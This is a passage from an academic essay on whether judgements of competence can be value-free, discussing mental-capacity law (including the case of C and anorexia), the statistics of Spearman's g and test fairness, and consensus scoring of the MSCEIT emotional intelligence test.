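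The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision, so the court had to decide whether she could use or weigh that information. Two psychiatrists thought she could not. They said she had closed her mind to the possibility of recovery, and one complained that she had not reached a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity but had barely recorded his reasons.

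MacDonald decided that C had capacity. He found from the medical records that the hospital's forecasts had been much less consistent than the two psychiatrists supposed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. At other times C had accepted the good forecast but given it no weight. "I know that I could get better," she told the third psychiatrist, "but I don't want it". She also gave other reasons, including pain, exhaustion and the fear of a lifetime on dialysis. In September she had refused dialysis and then agreed to it after her father and a friend intervened, which suggests that what people told her could still change her mind.

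MacDonald held that a person who can weigh a piece of information may decide how much weight to give it, including none. He accepted that C's reasons would alarm and possibly horrify many people, but said this was no evidence of incapacity. C had died by April 2016, according to a summary of *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*. MacDonald updated his statement of the principles in 2023 to take account of a Supreme Court decision, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*.

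The neutral reading of the Act works well here, since a judge who described C's outlook as egocentric could still find her capable. But MacDonald also wrote that the law leaves the weighing to the patient because society values personal autonomy, and he cited John Stuart Mill. That is close to the first doctor's belief in running one's own life. A moral value therefore helped to fix what counts as capacity, and lawmakers who cared more about survival could have written a test that C would have failed. The verdict on C still need not be a value judgement, because a judge can apply a rule without relying on the reasons for having it.

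A person who gives information no weight is also hard to distinguish from one who cannot weigh it, because both may make the same choice and say similar things about it. MacDonald called the case "finely balanced" and thought several readings of the evidence were reasonable. If he had found C unable to weigh her prognosis, he would have struggled to say whether the cause was a personality disorder or merely a stubborn character.

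### Whether information has the effect it ought to have

Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, argues that a description of a patient's mental processes could never settle whether she has used or weighed information. Suppose you warn a man at a crossing that a lorry is speeding through red lights. He understands you and then steps into its path. You would conclude that he had not used the information, because he did not respond to it as he should have. Banner thinks assessors make the same kind of judgement about patients. To find that a patient has used or weighed a risk, they have to decide whether it influenced her decision in the right way, and they cannot establish that with tests of memory and comprehension.

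Banner intends this "ought" to be weak. It requires reasonable connections between what the patient has heard, what she believes and values, and what she decides, but it does not dictate her choice. Banner also admits that the lorry example assumes the man wants to stay alive. With that assumption, the "ought" looks like the conditional advice that Elqayam and Evans accepted, such as "if you want to live, don't step out". An assessor could check whether a patient's choice fits her own aims without approving of those aims, and C would pass that check.

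Banner considers this option but thinks that courts and clinicians go further when they suspect a mental impairment. In a 1995 case, a chronically depressed woman refused to eat and explained herself very clearly. The judge cited her "acute self-analysis" as a reason to doubt she had made a true choice. Examples like this show that assessors sometimes look beyond whether a decision fits the patient's own aims, but not that the Act requires them to, and MacDonald's judgment suggests that it does not.

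Banner describes three kinds of norm that assessors may apply. One kind, epistemic norms, concerns beliefs. One woman refused an emergency Caesarean because she denied she was pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two who were grown up. An assessor can identify these errors without any moral or prudential view, so a finding of incapacity that relies on them can still be value-free. Banner warns against requiring patients to believe everything doctors tell them, since medical opinion is often uncertain. Even patients with delusions may have capacity. A court allowed a man with schizophrenia to refuse an amputation although he believed he was a world-famous doctor.

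Affective norms concern emotions. Banner discusses a patient with chronic depression who needs surgery for an ovarian tumour. She can discuss the options and knows that she will probably die without the operation, but does not care whether she lives or dies. Anyone who says that she lacks capacity because she feels too little must have some idea of how much a person ought to feel. Interviews may miss such indifference. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study of 92 inpatients with major depression, in which 22 showed impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning. The scores don't show whether the other 70 could all decide well or whether some of them were as indifferent as Banner's patient.

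Evaluative norms concern what the patient thinks important, and they threaten neutrality most directly. Banner and Szmukler later looked for a way to assess beliefs and values without simply imposing the clinician's own. Like Oaksford, they draw on Davidson's view of interpretation, and they look for beliefs that conflict with each other or with the world. Their example, a composite of real patients, is Mr Blythe, a 52-year-old financial adviser who has begun spending wildly and phoning clients at one in the morning. He says he has a special talent for picking investments, but his record is modest. He has made no plans in case he loses everything, and he cannot see that the calls might drive clients away. Banner and Szmukler think these facts point towards incapacity, and an assessor could establish all of them without judging his goals.

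But they also count a marked change in values against Mr Blythe, who now puts work far ahead of his family. C did well by this standard because her priorities had hardly changed in decades. A recent religious convert might do badly, even if her new values were entirely her own.

### Anorexia nervosa

Some people with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they may die, and still refuse treatment. They can often explain the danger accurately, and many pass the usual assessments of capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, in which 46 had full capacity according to clinicians and 43 according to the MacCAT-T.

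Some patients who refuse treatment are wrong about the facts of their own case. *First, do no harm* argues that patients with anorexia are often good at listing the risks but fail to appreciate how those risks apply to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* notes that many such patients are clear that they do not want to die but may not see death as imminent. A doctor who finds that a patient has misjudged her chances is making an epistemic criticism.

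Other patients want to eat but cannot. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, quote a patient who longed for the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but when the moment came, her hands shook and she wanted to throw it across the room. An assessor can see that something is wrong just by comparing what this patient does with what she wants. English judges tend to describe such compulsions as an inability to weigh information, and the Mental Capacity Act's Code of Practice does the same.

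The hardest cases are patients who are not mistaken about the facts and do not struggle against their own refusal. Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed people with anorexia and proposed that the illness can produce "pathological values", making thinness matter more than survival. C also ranked something above survival, and the court left that choice to her. If patients with anorexia should have less freedom than C, the reason must be that their values come from an illness. But C had a diagnosis too, since two psychiatrists thought she had a personality disorder. The length of time she had held her values cannot by itself justify the difference either, because the women in the Elzakkers study had been ill for nearly nine years on average.

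An assessor therefore needs some way to recognise a pathological value other than by disapproving of it. Banner doubts that any standard can separate such values from unusual but legitimate ones, like those of some religious believers. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessors reason circularly, inferring incapacity from the anorexia itself.

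*Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders, using a case description. Twenty-three per cent of the 53 physicians in Japan thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide, as did 32 per cent of 85 in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent of 85 in the United States. Those who thought so put significantly more emphasis on patients' pathological values than the other physicians did. The survey does not show whether concern about these values led them to that conclusion or they cited the values to support it.

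Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, compare how the English courts treat anorexia and alcohol dependence. Ms X had both. The court found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to decide about drinking, although her drinking could also kill her. The judge relied on expert evidence that she chose when to drink more or less and could weigh the consequences. Craigie and Davies argue that judges more generally treat a compulsion not to eat as an inability to weigh information, but do not treat a compulsion to drink the same way. They attribute the difference to unacknowledged value judgements about the two conditions. Their evidence on alcohol is limited, because they found only one reported case that considered dependence as a ground for incapacity. The experts may also have been right that Ms X had more control over her drinking than over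 her eating.

### How doctors and judges apply the test

Spencer and colleagues audited the psychiatry team that advises other departments at King's College Hospital in London. In three sample months between 2011 and 2013, the team received 949 referrals and recorded 72 assessments of capacity. Assessors found capacity in 26 of the 32 patients who agreed with the proposed treatment or plan, but in only 10 of the 40 who did not. On its face, this is what one would expect if doctors treated refusal as a sign of incapacity.

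An odds ratio expresses the size of the gap. Among the patients who did not agree, 30 lacked capacity and 10 had it, so the odds of lacking it were 3 to 1. Among those who agreed, the odds were 6 to 26, or about 0.23 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 13. Spencer and colleagues then estimated the separate effect of three factors, with each adjusted for the other two:

| Factor | Odds ratio for a finding of incapacity | 95% confidence interval |
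|---|---|---|
| More severe consequences | 24.4 | 3.47 to 171.8 |
| Patient did not agree | 21.8 | 4.0 to 118.8 |
| Assessor was a doctor, not a nurse | 14.9 | 2.1 to 104.5 |

The intervals are very wide because the sample is small. For patients who did not agree, the data fit both a fourfold increase in the odds and an increase of more than a hundredfold.

How patients reached the team may explain much of the pattern. Doctors usually asked for a second opinion when a patient with a possible mental disorder had refused treatment and might come to serious harm. Doctors had little reason to call a psychiatrist if a patient who refused was obviously capable, so the refusals in the audit came mostly from patients whose capacity somebody already doubted. Adjusting for the three factors cannot correct this, because the selection happened before the assessments. The 40 patients who did not agree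 also include some who could not express a choice, which is itself a ground for incapacity. The same illness can also cause both a refusal and an inability to decide.

The notes do not help much, because 38 of the 72 assessments mentioned none of the four legal abilities and only 10 covered the full legal criteria. Spencer and colleagues think the pattern suggests clinicians are judging by outcome, but they largely expected it because of the referral bias. The audit's findings are compatible with assessors letting their view of the refusal affect their verdict, but they do not show that this happened.

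Judges write down far more of their reasoning. Kane and colleagues screened 433 judgments from the Court of Appeal and the Court of Protection, which rules on capacity. They found 131 that gave reasons for a finding about capacity, and sorted 1,416 passages from these into nine kinds of reason. Two researchers independently coded 138 of the passages, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

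| Ability that the judge or expert cited | Share of all 1,416 passages | Share of 40 passages on eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| To appreciate | 41% | 60% |
| To grasp information or concepts | 20% | 3% |
| To reason | 15% | 13% |
| To remember | 14% | 0% |
| To imagine or abstract | 8% | 3% |
| To value or care | 4% | 28% |
| To give coherent reasons | 4% | 10% |
| To express a stable preference | 2% | 0% |
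| To think the decision through non-impulsively | 2% | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some passages contained more than one reason. Most of the reasons concern what the person believes, remembers or can work out. Even of the passages that judges tied to "use or weigh", only 8 per cent were about valuing or caring. So not every finding under that heading is a disguised view of how someone ought to live.

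Valuing or caring appears much more often in the cases about eating disorders, though these involved only five people. Kane and colleagues distinguish being unable to value something from having unusual values. They illustrate the inability by quoting a judgment about a patient whose compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others", and an intact ability by quoting MacDonald on C. Both women let other concerns outweigh survival. The study shows that judges draw this distinction, but counting passages cannot show whether they draw it correctly. The researchers found no explicit link to any of the Act's four criteria in 42 per cent of the passages.

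### Three ways to repair the test

*Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proposes clearer criteria. "Understand" would mean only grasping information. Anyone who says that a person cannot use or weigh information would have to specify what has gone wrong, such as a failure to imagine, appreciate, care or reason. C's psychiatrists would have had to say whether she disbelieved the forecast, could not think flexibly about it, or could not care about it. Each claim needs different evidence, and an assessor could check the first without considering C's values. The proposal would expose value judgements that the vague phrase "use or weigh" now hides. It would not remove them, because an assessor who writes that a patient is unable to care would still have to say how being unable to care differs from caring about other things.

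Harcarik and colleagues want to add an "ability to value" to the American model. This ability consists of having values, having access to them, reasoning with them, and acting on the result. In their example, someone deciding whether to have a flu vaccination may know all the facts, but she cannot decide unless something matters to her, such as her health or convenience. A deeply depressed patient may have no values that bear on the decision, or may be unable to reach the ones she has. A patient with anorexia who swings between wanting help and wanting to run away may be unable to reason her way to a stable choice. The patient who could not eat the melon had reached a decision but could not act on it.

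On this account, an assessor examines how a patient uses her values, not whether they are good. Harcarik and colleagues apply it to a man who wants a healthy leg amputated because it feels alien to him. He values relief from the distress this causes, compares a future with the leg to one without it, and chooses accordingly. They find that his ability to value is not impaired.

Harcarik and colleagues would find incapacity only if the impairment is substantial and results from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They add the second condition to stop clinicians from treating unusual values as incapacity. Applying either condition may still require value judgements, because their account does not specify where the threshold for "substantial" lies, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can identify a dysfunction without a view of how minds ought to work. The account also implies that a patient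 with anorexia who calmly and consistently prefers thinness to survival may have capacity. A clinician who finds that unacceptable would have to object to the value itself.

Appelbaum has a more practical worry about adding criteria. He would first want to know whether a new criterion identifies people who are impaired, excludes those who are not, and leads different assessors to the same judgement. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no such data, but reply that this is a reason to collect some rather than to keep a model that fails to identify these patients.

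The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins proposes that a person can lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. An assessor applying this test has to judge what is good for the patient, so a finding of incapacity on these grounds could not be value-free. But the value judgement would be explicit, so the patient's family or a court could challenge it.

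A third kind of repair makes the required level of ability rise with the risk. Someone choosing between two mild painkillers would need less ability than someone refusing an operation that would save her life. Grisso and Appelbaum treated capacity as sensitive to risk in 1998. Spencer and colleagues cite a later study in which clinicians judged capacity this way after watching simulated interviews about joining research. The idea is appealing because a wrong verdict does more harm when more is at stake. It also makes explicit that the value enters in setting the required level of ability.

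If the standard of competence rises with the severity of the consequences, a patient can oddly be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, even though both answers settle the same question and depend on the same information. If ability could be scored out of 10, for example, she might score 6 when accepting requires 5 and refusing requires 7. Such a standard would produce the high odds ratio for severe consequences in the audit, but the referral bias could produce it too.

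English law does not openly require assessors to be surer of their verdict when more is at stake. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities for every decision, from a blood test to life-saving treatment. The Act does let risk matter in a more neutral way, because a patient must understand the foreseeable consequences of her choice, and grave decisions often have more consequences to understand.

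If the standard for capacity rises with risk, the assessor must also rank the possible outcomes, and the result can depend on whose ranking is used. C's doctors saw stopping dialysis as the dangerous choice, but C thought continuing was more dangerous because she might survive into an old age she did not want. By her values, accepting treatment would have required more ability than refusing it.

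## Intelligence tests and the choice of abilities

The Mental Capacity Act lists the abilities that a patient needs to make a decision. No statute does the same for intelligence, so the psychologists who write intelligence tests have to choose the abilities themselves. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first such test in France in 1905. They arranged 30 tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li 2023) explains that the test was meant to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties. A test with that purpose ought to examine the abilities pupils need in lessons, such as attention, memory and a grasp of words, but it need not examine practical or social skills such as mending a net or settling a quarrel.

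Lewis Terman published an American revision of the Binet-Simon intelligence test in 1916. *Values in Psychometrics* (Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova, 2021) describes his support for eugenics, the programme of trying to improve a population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Terman expected mental tests to bring "high-grade defectives" under the surveillance of society.

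A child could give the same answers whichever of the two purposes the test served, so neither purpose makes the score a value judgement. But Binet and Simon chose their tasks with schools in mind, and saying that a child is likely to struggle at school is a much narrower claim than saying that the child is unintelligent.

### How psychologists infer g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He attributed this to a single factor, now known as Spearman's g, that contributes to performance in every subject. Psychologists infer g from the correlations between test scores rather than observing it directly. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

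Suppose that a group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. If we put all the scores on a common scale, the model for each test is:

score = loading × g + everything else

"Everything else" includes luck and any skill that only this test requires. If these leftovers are unrelated to g and to one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles, the model implies these correlations:

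| Pair of tests | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

In practice psychologists calculate the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, they can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, divide by the correlation between those two tests and take the square root: √(0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42) = 0.8. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that g accounts for, which here is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 per cent for arithmetic and 36 per cent for puzzles.

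Three tests provide little check on the theory, because some set of loadings will fit most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth test could count against it. If a spelling test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary. If they actually correlate at 0.60, they must share something besides g, presumably a skill with words. Psychologists usually deal with this by building a hierarchy. They group similar tests under narrower factors, such as verbal ability or memory, and then infer g from the correlations between those factors.

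Positive correlations between mental tests are very common. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. Tests can correlate in this way without a single ability behind them all. For example, three tests might draw on three unrelated abilities that vary equally: the first test on A and B, the second on B and C, and the third on A and C. Each pair of tests shares one ability out of two, so every correlation is 0.5. A single factor with loadings of about 0.71 would reproduce these correlations exactly, although no ability contributes to all three tests. McFarland used computer simulations to explore this possibility in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*,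 Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it is a cognitive trait.

### Studying g without the word of praise

"Intelligent" is a thick word, so someone who wants a value-free science of intelligence can propose to study g, the general factor in test scores, and leave evaluation to others. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham take roughly this approach in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). They collected 97 samples of test results from 52,340 people in 31 countries. A single factor emerged from 71 of the samples, and another 23 produced several factors with one general factor above them. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation in scores, which is similar to the figure for Western samples.

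Different cultures mean different things by "intelligence", and some prize social responsibility or respect more than quickness. Warne and Burningham think these differences are irrelevant to the science. They compare using popular beliefs as evidence about intelligence to using them as evidence for elves. According to Alex Fradera's report on the study for the British Psychological Society, they doubt people will ever agree on what the word means, but think psychologists can still study properties that all human minds share. In *Is Intelligence Just a Western Concept*, published by the testing company Riot IQ, Warne adds that g hardly depends on a verbal definition, because psychologists derive it statistically.

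This position is strong because the stranger who might be unable to sort patients as the doctors do could still calculate g from a table of scores, without knowing why anyone cares about vocabulary or puzzles. In this case, at least, Hare seems right that a scientist can keep the description without the evaluation.

However, the calculation relies on existing scoring keys. In one part of a widely used adult intelligence test, people explain practical circumstances, and somebody had to decide which explanations earn points. Also, if g is only a pattern in a population's scores, it is not in itself an ability to do anything well. To call a child competent because of her g, a psychologist has to add that some ability produces the pattern and that having more of that ability is better in some respect.

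The word "intelligence" is a term of praise, and it is hard to avoid. In Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne describes the same results as strong evidence that "what we call 'intelligence'" is not unique to Americans. Warne (2020) is more guarded in *Intelligence Is a Western Concept that Does Not Apply to Non-Western Cultures*, a chapter named after the view it disputes. He grants there that it would be naïve to deny the influence of Western culture on intelligence tests.

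### Whether a stable g answers the critics

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson does not think that values are so easy to remove. Anderson (2002), in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, used research on intelligence as a case against strong forms of value-neutrality. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li restate and extend her arguments, and three of their points bear on g:

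- The nature of g may depend on which tests psychologists put in the battery, meaning the set of tests that people take together.
- Defining g leaves the narrower mental abilities undefined.
- Psychologists defend their tests by showing that the scores predict outcomes that people value.

The size of the general factor depends on which tests are in the battery. In notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), Warne discusses a sample in which the first factor accounted for 86.3 per cent of the variation. The battery had only four tests, and three were written tests of verbal content, so they were bound to correlate strongly.

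There is good evidence that different batteries mostly identify the same factor. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) analysed the scores of 436 adults, mainly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses and relatives, on three batteries with 42 tests in all. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another emphasised patterns and non-verbal reasoning, and the third was more balanced. They inferred a separate g from each battery, and the three correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A 2008 follow-up, *Still just 1 g*, used five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. It reports correlations of at least 0.95, except for those that involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which fell as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, so it is not a varied battery.

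These results largely refute the objection that g is an artefact of the choice of tests. They do not show that psychologists can decide which abilities count as mental without a prior view of what a mental ability is. Before calculating anything, Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability, although including it would hardly have changed a correlation of 0.99.

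Correlations alone cannot determine which abilities an intelligence test should cover. A defender of g could propose including whatever correlates positively with the other tests, but that rule would admit height, which correlates slightly with intelligence scores. We exclude height because it is not mental, which does not look like a moral or political judgement. So the need for a criterion besides correlation does not show that the choice of abilities must depend on non-epistemic values.

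The point about narrower abilities holds even if g is perfectly stable. Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the remainder as "noise". Psychologists also disagree about how to divide that remainder. Johnson and colleagues found a distinct verbal factor in one of the batteries they analysed, but the psychologists who designed that battery had found none in their own sample. This may be an ordinary scientific disagreement that better data would settle.

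Values affect the result more clearly when someone combines scores for narrower abilities into one overall judgement. Suppose Maya scores 120 on verbal tests and 100 on spatial ones, while Tom scores 100 and 120. If verbal ability counts double, Maya's average is about 113 and Tom's is about 107. If spatial ability counts double, the figures are reversed. A school that trains interpreters could defend the first weighting, and a school that trains surveyors could defend the second, without either being wrong about g.

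The argument about outcomes concerns predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts something else. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, held that a test is valid if it improves predictions about performance in a "larger, more important sphere of activity". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that health, schooling and jobs are important because people value them. They are right, but the correlation between a test score and a person's later income does not depend on whether anyone values income. A researcher can report that correlation without making a value judgement, but makes one by adding that the test measures *intelligence* because it predicts the things that matter. A factor that predicted only success at crosswords could be just as stable across test batteries, but few people would call it general intelligence.

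Acting on a prediction can also help make it true. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. If children with low scores then receive less teaching, their lower achievement will seem to confirm the test. A researcher who cares only about truth has to allow for this too, because the correlation between scores and achievement would be real but partly caused by the school's decision.

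### Herbal medicine in a Kenyan village

The psychologist Robert Sternberg, a longstanding critic of conventional intelligence tests, argues that they miss practical intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to acquire, organise and apply tacit knowledge. This is knowledge that people pick up without formal teaching. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a study that he and his colleagues carried out with 43 boys and 42 girls, aged 12 to 15, in a rural village in western Kenya. Most of the children had parasitic infections, and the villagers thought that children needed to know about the natural medicines used against illness. The researchers tested the children's knowledge of these medicines, gave them conventional tests of reasoning and vocabulary, and measured their achievement at school.

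Children's knowledge of medicines had either trivial or significantly negative correlations with their scores on the conventional tests, even when the researchers took the families' social and economic position into account. If g contributed to performance on every mental test, these correlations should have been somewhat positive. If the medicines test were added to a conventional battery, its loading on g would probably be close to zero or negative. A psychologist who chose tests by their correlations would therefore drop it, while the villagers might keep it and drop the abstract puzzles instead.

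The study is weaker evidence for a second kind of intelligence. With 85 children, any correlation between about −0.21 and 0.21 could easily arise by chance. The test also measured how much the children had learned, which would depend on who taught them. Sternberg's team suggested that some families saw little use in formal schooling, so their children may have spent more time on local knowledge and less on lessons. That would explain a negative correlation without a separate practical ability. Apprentice carpenters, similarly, may know more about joints and less about algebra than their friends at school.

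The psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a long critique of practical intelligence in 2003. In the notes, Warne quotes her view that lay beliefs about intelligence can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm a theory. Warne also points out that several of the 97 samples came from researchers who doubt the importance of g, including Sternberg, and that nearly all of them still produced g. However, a set of tests can produce a general factor even if one of the tests has little relation to it.

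One can argue for including the medicines without the theory of practical intelligence, because a battery that omits them does not measure knowledge that these children could use when they were ill. Researchers found a similar division among Yup'ik adolescents in Alaska, where urban children did better on a conventional test of acquired knowledge and rural children did better on a test of everyday local knowledge. Anyone who has to choose one of these tests for both groups needs a reason other than g to prefer it.

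Sternberg's reason is that intelligence is adaptation to one's environment. In *Context sensitive cognitive and educational testing*, Sternberg (2017) imagines a test in which the assessor sends the candidate out to hunt. He thinks this might be an appropriate test for people who live far from shops and power lines. Weber's complaint about the word "adapted" applies to this definition. A Kenyan girl who learns the medicines is well prepared to stay in the village, while one who learns algebra is better prepared to leave it. We can't call either girl better adapted without a view about which life she should be preparing for.

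### Values in the mathematics of testing

Psychometrics is the discipline that develops the statistical models behind such tests. Much of it concerns no particular ability at all, so it might seem safe from disputes about herbs and algebra. Wijsen and colleagues nevertheless identify four values in it:

- quantity, or treating people as having more or less of the same ability rather than different kinds of ability
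- objectivity, or removing personal judgement from testing
- fairness between groups of test-takers
- utility, or preferring a useful model to a true one

Wijsen and colleagues think that each of these choices has a moral side and that psychometricians could have chosen differently. Louis Thurstone, for example, described people by a profile of several abilities instead of a single rank. Treating differences as a matter of degree contradicts the old racist claim that some people belong to a different and inferior kind. Wijsen and colleagues admit that this is an ironic defence of a technology that ranks people, and that many of its founders were eugenicists. Removing personal judgement protects candidates from a teacher's prejudices, but it also gives power to those who design and run the tests.

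The claim that quantity has a moral side is the least convincing. A model in which ability varies by degree fits the belief that people are fundamentally equal, but it does not presuppose that belief, since someone who rejects it could use the same model. The preference for utility depends more clearly on values, because people have to decide whom a model should be useful to. A university may want to rank applicants, while a teacher may want to know which skills a pupil lacks.

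Fairness is the best example, because psychometricians define it in several conflicting ways. Under one definition, called measurement invariance, a test is fair if it measures ability in the same way in every group. Under another, it is fair if the same score predicts the same later success in every group. Suppose a test measures ability in the same way at two schools, where the average scores are 110 and 90, and 80 per cent of the variation in scores at each school reflects real differences in ability. The best estimate of a pupil's ability then lies a fifth of the way from her score towards her school's average, so a pupil who scores 100 has an estimated ability of 102 at the first school and 98 at the second. If ability alone determines success at college, the same score predicts different success for these two pupils, so the test is fair by the first definition but unfair by the second.

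A university could also define a fair test as one that selects a representative share of each group. Wijsen and colleagues conclude that technical criteria alone cannot settle which definition to use. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, since it proves that the definitions conflict but gives no reason to prefer one. They want psychometricians to state and examine their values, and do not regard the problem as a reason to reject psychometrics.

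### When values decide the result

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas worries about the opposite danger, that moral commitments lead people to reject findings about intelligence. He is concerned with research on average differences in test scores between racial groups, especially the hypothesis that these differences are partly genetic. *Science Is Not Always “Self-Correcting”* (Cofnas 2016) collects statements from scholars who oppose such research. Howard Gardner, who proposed the theory of multiple intelligences, called the other side "the bad guys" and said that his own approach would remain useful "even if the scientific evidence doesn't support it". Daniel Dennett wrote that he would be strongly tempted to misrepresent a message if he thought it too dangerous for a fair hearing.

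Sternberg argued that no science is value-free, because deciding to study group differences is already a value judgement. Cofnas grants that choosing a topic is a value judgement, but replies that the facts don't depend on it. Weber would have agreed with this reply. Cofnas also argues that false beliefs lead to bad policy, so suppressing an unwelcome truth will probably harm the people it was meant to protect.

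Cofnas is right to object when a scientist rejects a well-supported finding only because it is unwelcome. But his examples do not show that the disputed hypothesis is well supported. He cites a 1984 survey in which 94 per cent of experts saw evidence that genes contribute to differences in IQ among white Americans. Evidence about differences within one population does not explain why the averages of two populations differ. Unequal schooling could produce a gap between groups even if genes explained much of the variation within each. Warne and Burningham, firm defenders of g, warn that their own results cannot be used to compare societies, because nobody has shown that the tests work the same way in each.

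Hicks (2024) makes a related point about a later exchange in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*. Even if critics of this research let politics affect their arguments, the research itself may still be political. Hicks goes much further in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, arguing that the scientific community should marginalise racist and sexist research on moral grounds, whether or not it also has technical faults. This view concerns which research a community should support and doesn't settle what a given set of data shows.

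Philip Kitcher's position is harder to classify. Kitcher accepts that everyone should believe a hypothesis about human beings if there is enough evidence but, like Rudner, thinks that more evidence should be required when a mistake would do more harm. Cofnas objects that this lets politics determine what people believe. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li agree with Kitcher about how much evidence to require, but they also think that once researchers have settled the background questions, only epistemic values should decide how they judge the results. Both sides reject distorting the evidence, but they disagree about whether the possible harm of an error can justify requiring more of it. Jeffrey's advice would let a researcher avoid part of this dispute.

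Values that define an ability are therefore different from values that decide what a study finds, though a careless or dishonest researcher can use one in place of the other. Wanting a test that favours neither boys nor girls may be a good reason for a publisher to remove every question on which they differ. But if the publisher then announces that boys and girls have turned out to be equally intelligent on average, it is presenting a result of its own editing as a discovery about them.

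Anderson later complained that philosophers had not done enough to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of values in science. Her criterion is that values must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. By that criterion, a psychologist may test knowledge of herbal medicines because Kenyan villagers value it, but may not discard the children's scores because the correlations are inconvenient.

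## Social and emotional competence when the majority sets the answer

If everyone in a town got a sum wrong, the right answer would stay the same. It is harder to say what makes an answer right when the question is how happy a face looks or whether a remark was rude. Psychologists have often marked such questions by finding out what most people would say.

### Scoring a test of emotional intelligence

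The psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso define emotional intelligence as the ability to reason about emotions and to use them in reasoning. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) covers four parts of this ability: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding how they combine and change, and managing them.

Its scoring key does not pick out one right answer to each question. Instead, a test-taker earns the share of a large norm sample who chose the same answer. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*, give the example of a face in which 56 per cent of the sample see a moderate amount of happiness. Anyone who agrees with them scores 0.56. A second key uses the same arithmetic with the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion. Suppose the answers about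 the face came out like this:

| Amount of happiness | Score if the norm sample sets the key | Score if the 21 experts set the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.05 (1 expert) |
| Slight | 0.12 | 0.10 (2 experts) |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.67 (14 experts) |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.14 (3 experts) |
| Extreme | 0.08 | 0.05 (1 expert) |

With either key, a test-taker gets the highest possible total by choosing the most popular answer every time. Someone who notices that the smile is forced and answers "none" gets almost no credit.

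When Mayer and his colleagues scored more than 2,000 people by both keys, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. This gives only limited support to the public's answers. Twenty-one people picked at random would probably produce much the same key as the norm sample, so the correlation does not show that the 21 were experts. The experts could also have corrected the public on a few of the 141 questions without changing total scores much. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003) offers better evidence of expertise. It reports that the experts agreed with one another more than members of the norm sample did, which we would not expect of a random group. This was particularly true of questions where research gives clearer answers, such as those about faces.

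### Whether a perceptive minority can score well

The psychologists Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews had criticised an earlier version of the test, whose experts were two of its own authors. In their data, the general factor from scores based on the experts' answers correlated at only 0.26 with the one from scores based on the public's answers. They suspected that the test measured conformity, and pointed out that an artist who finds an original way to express an emotion may understand emotions better than the majority.

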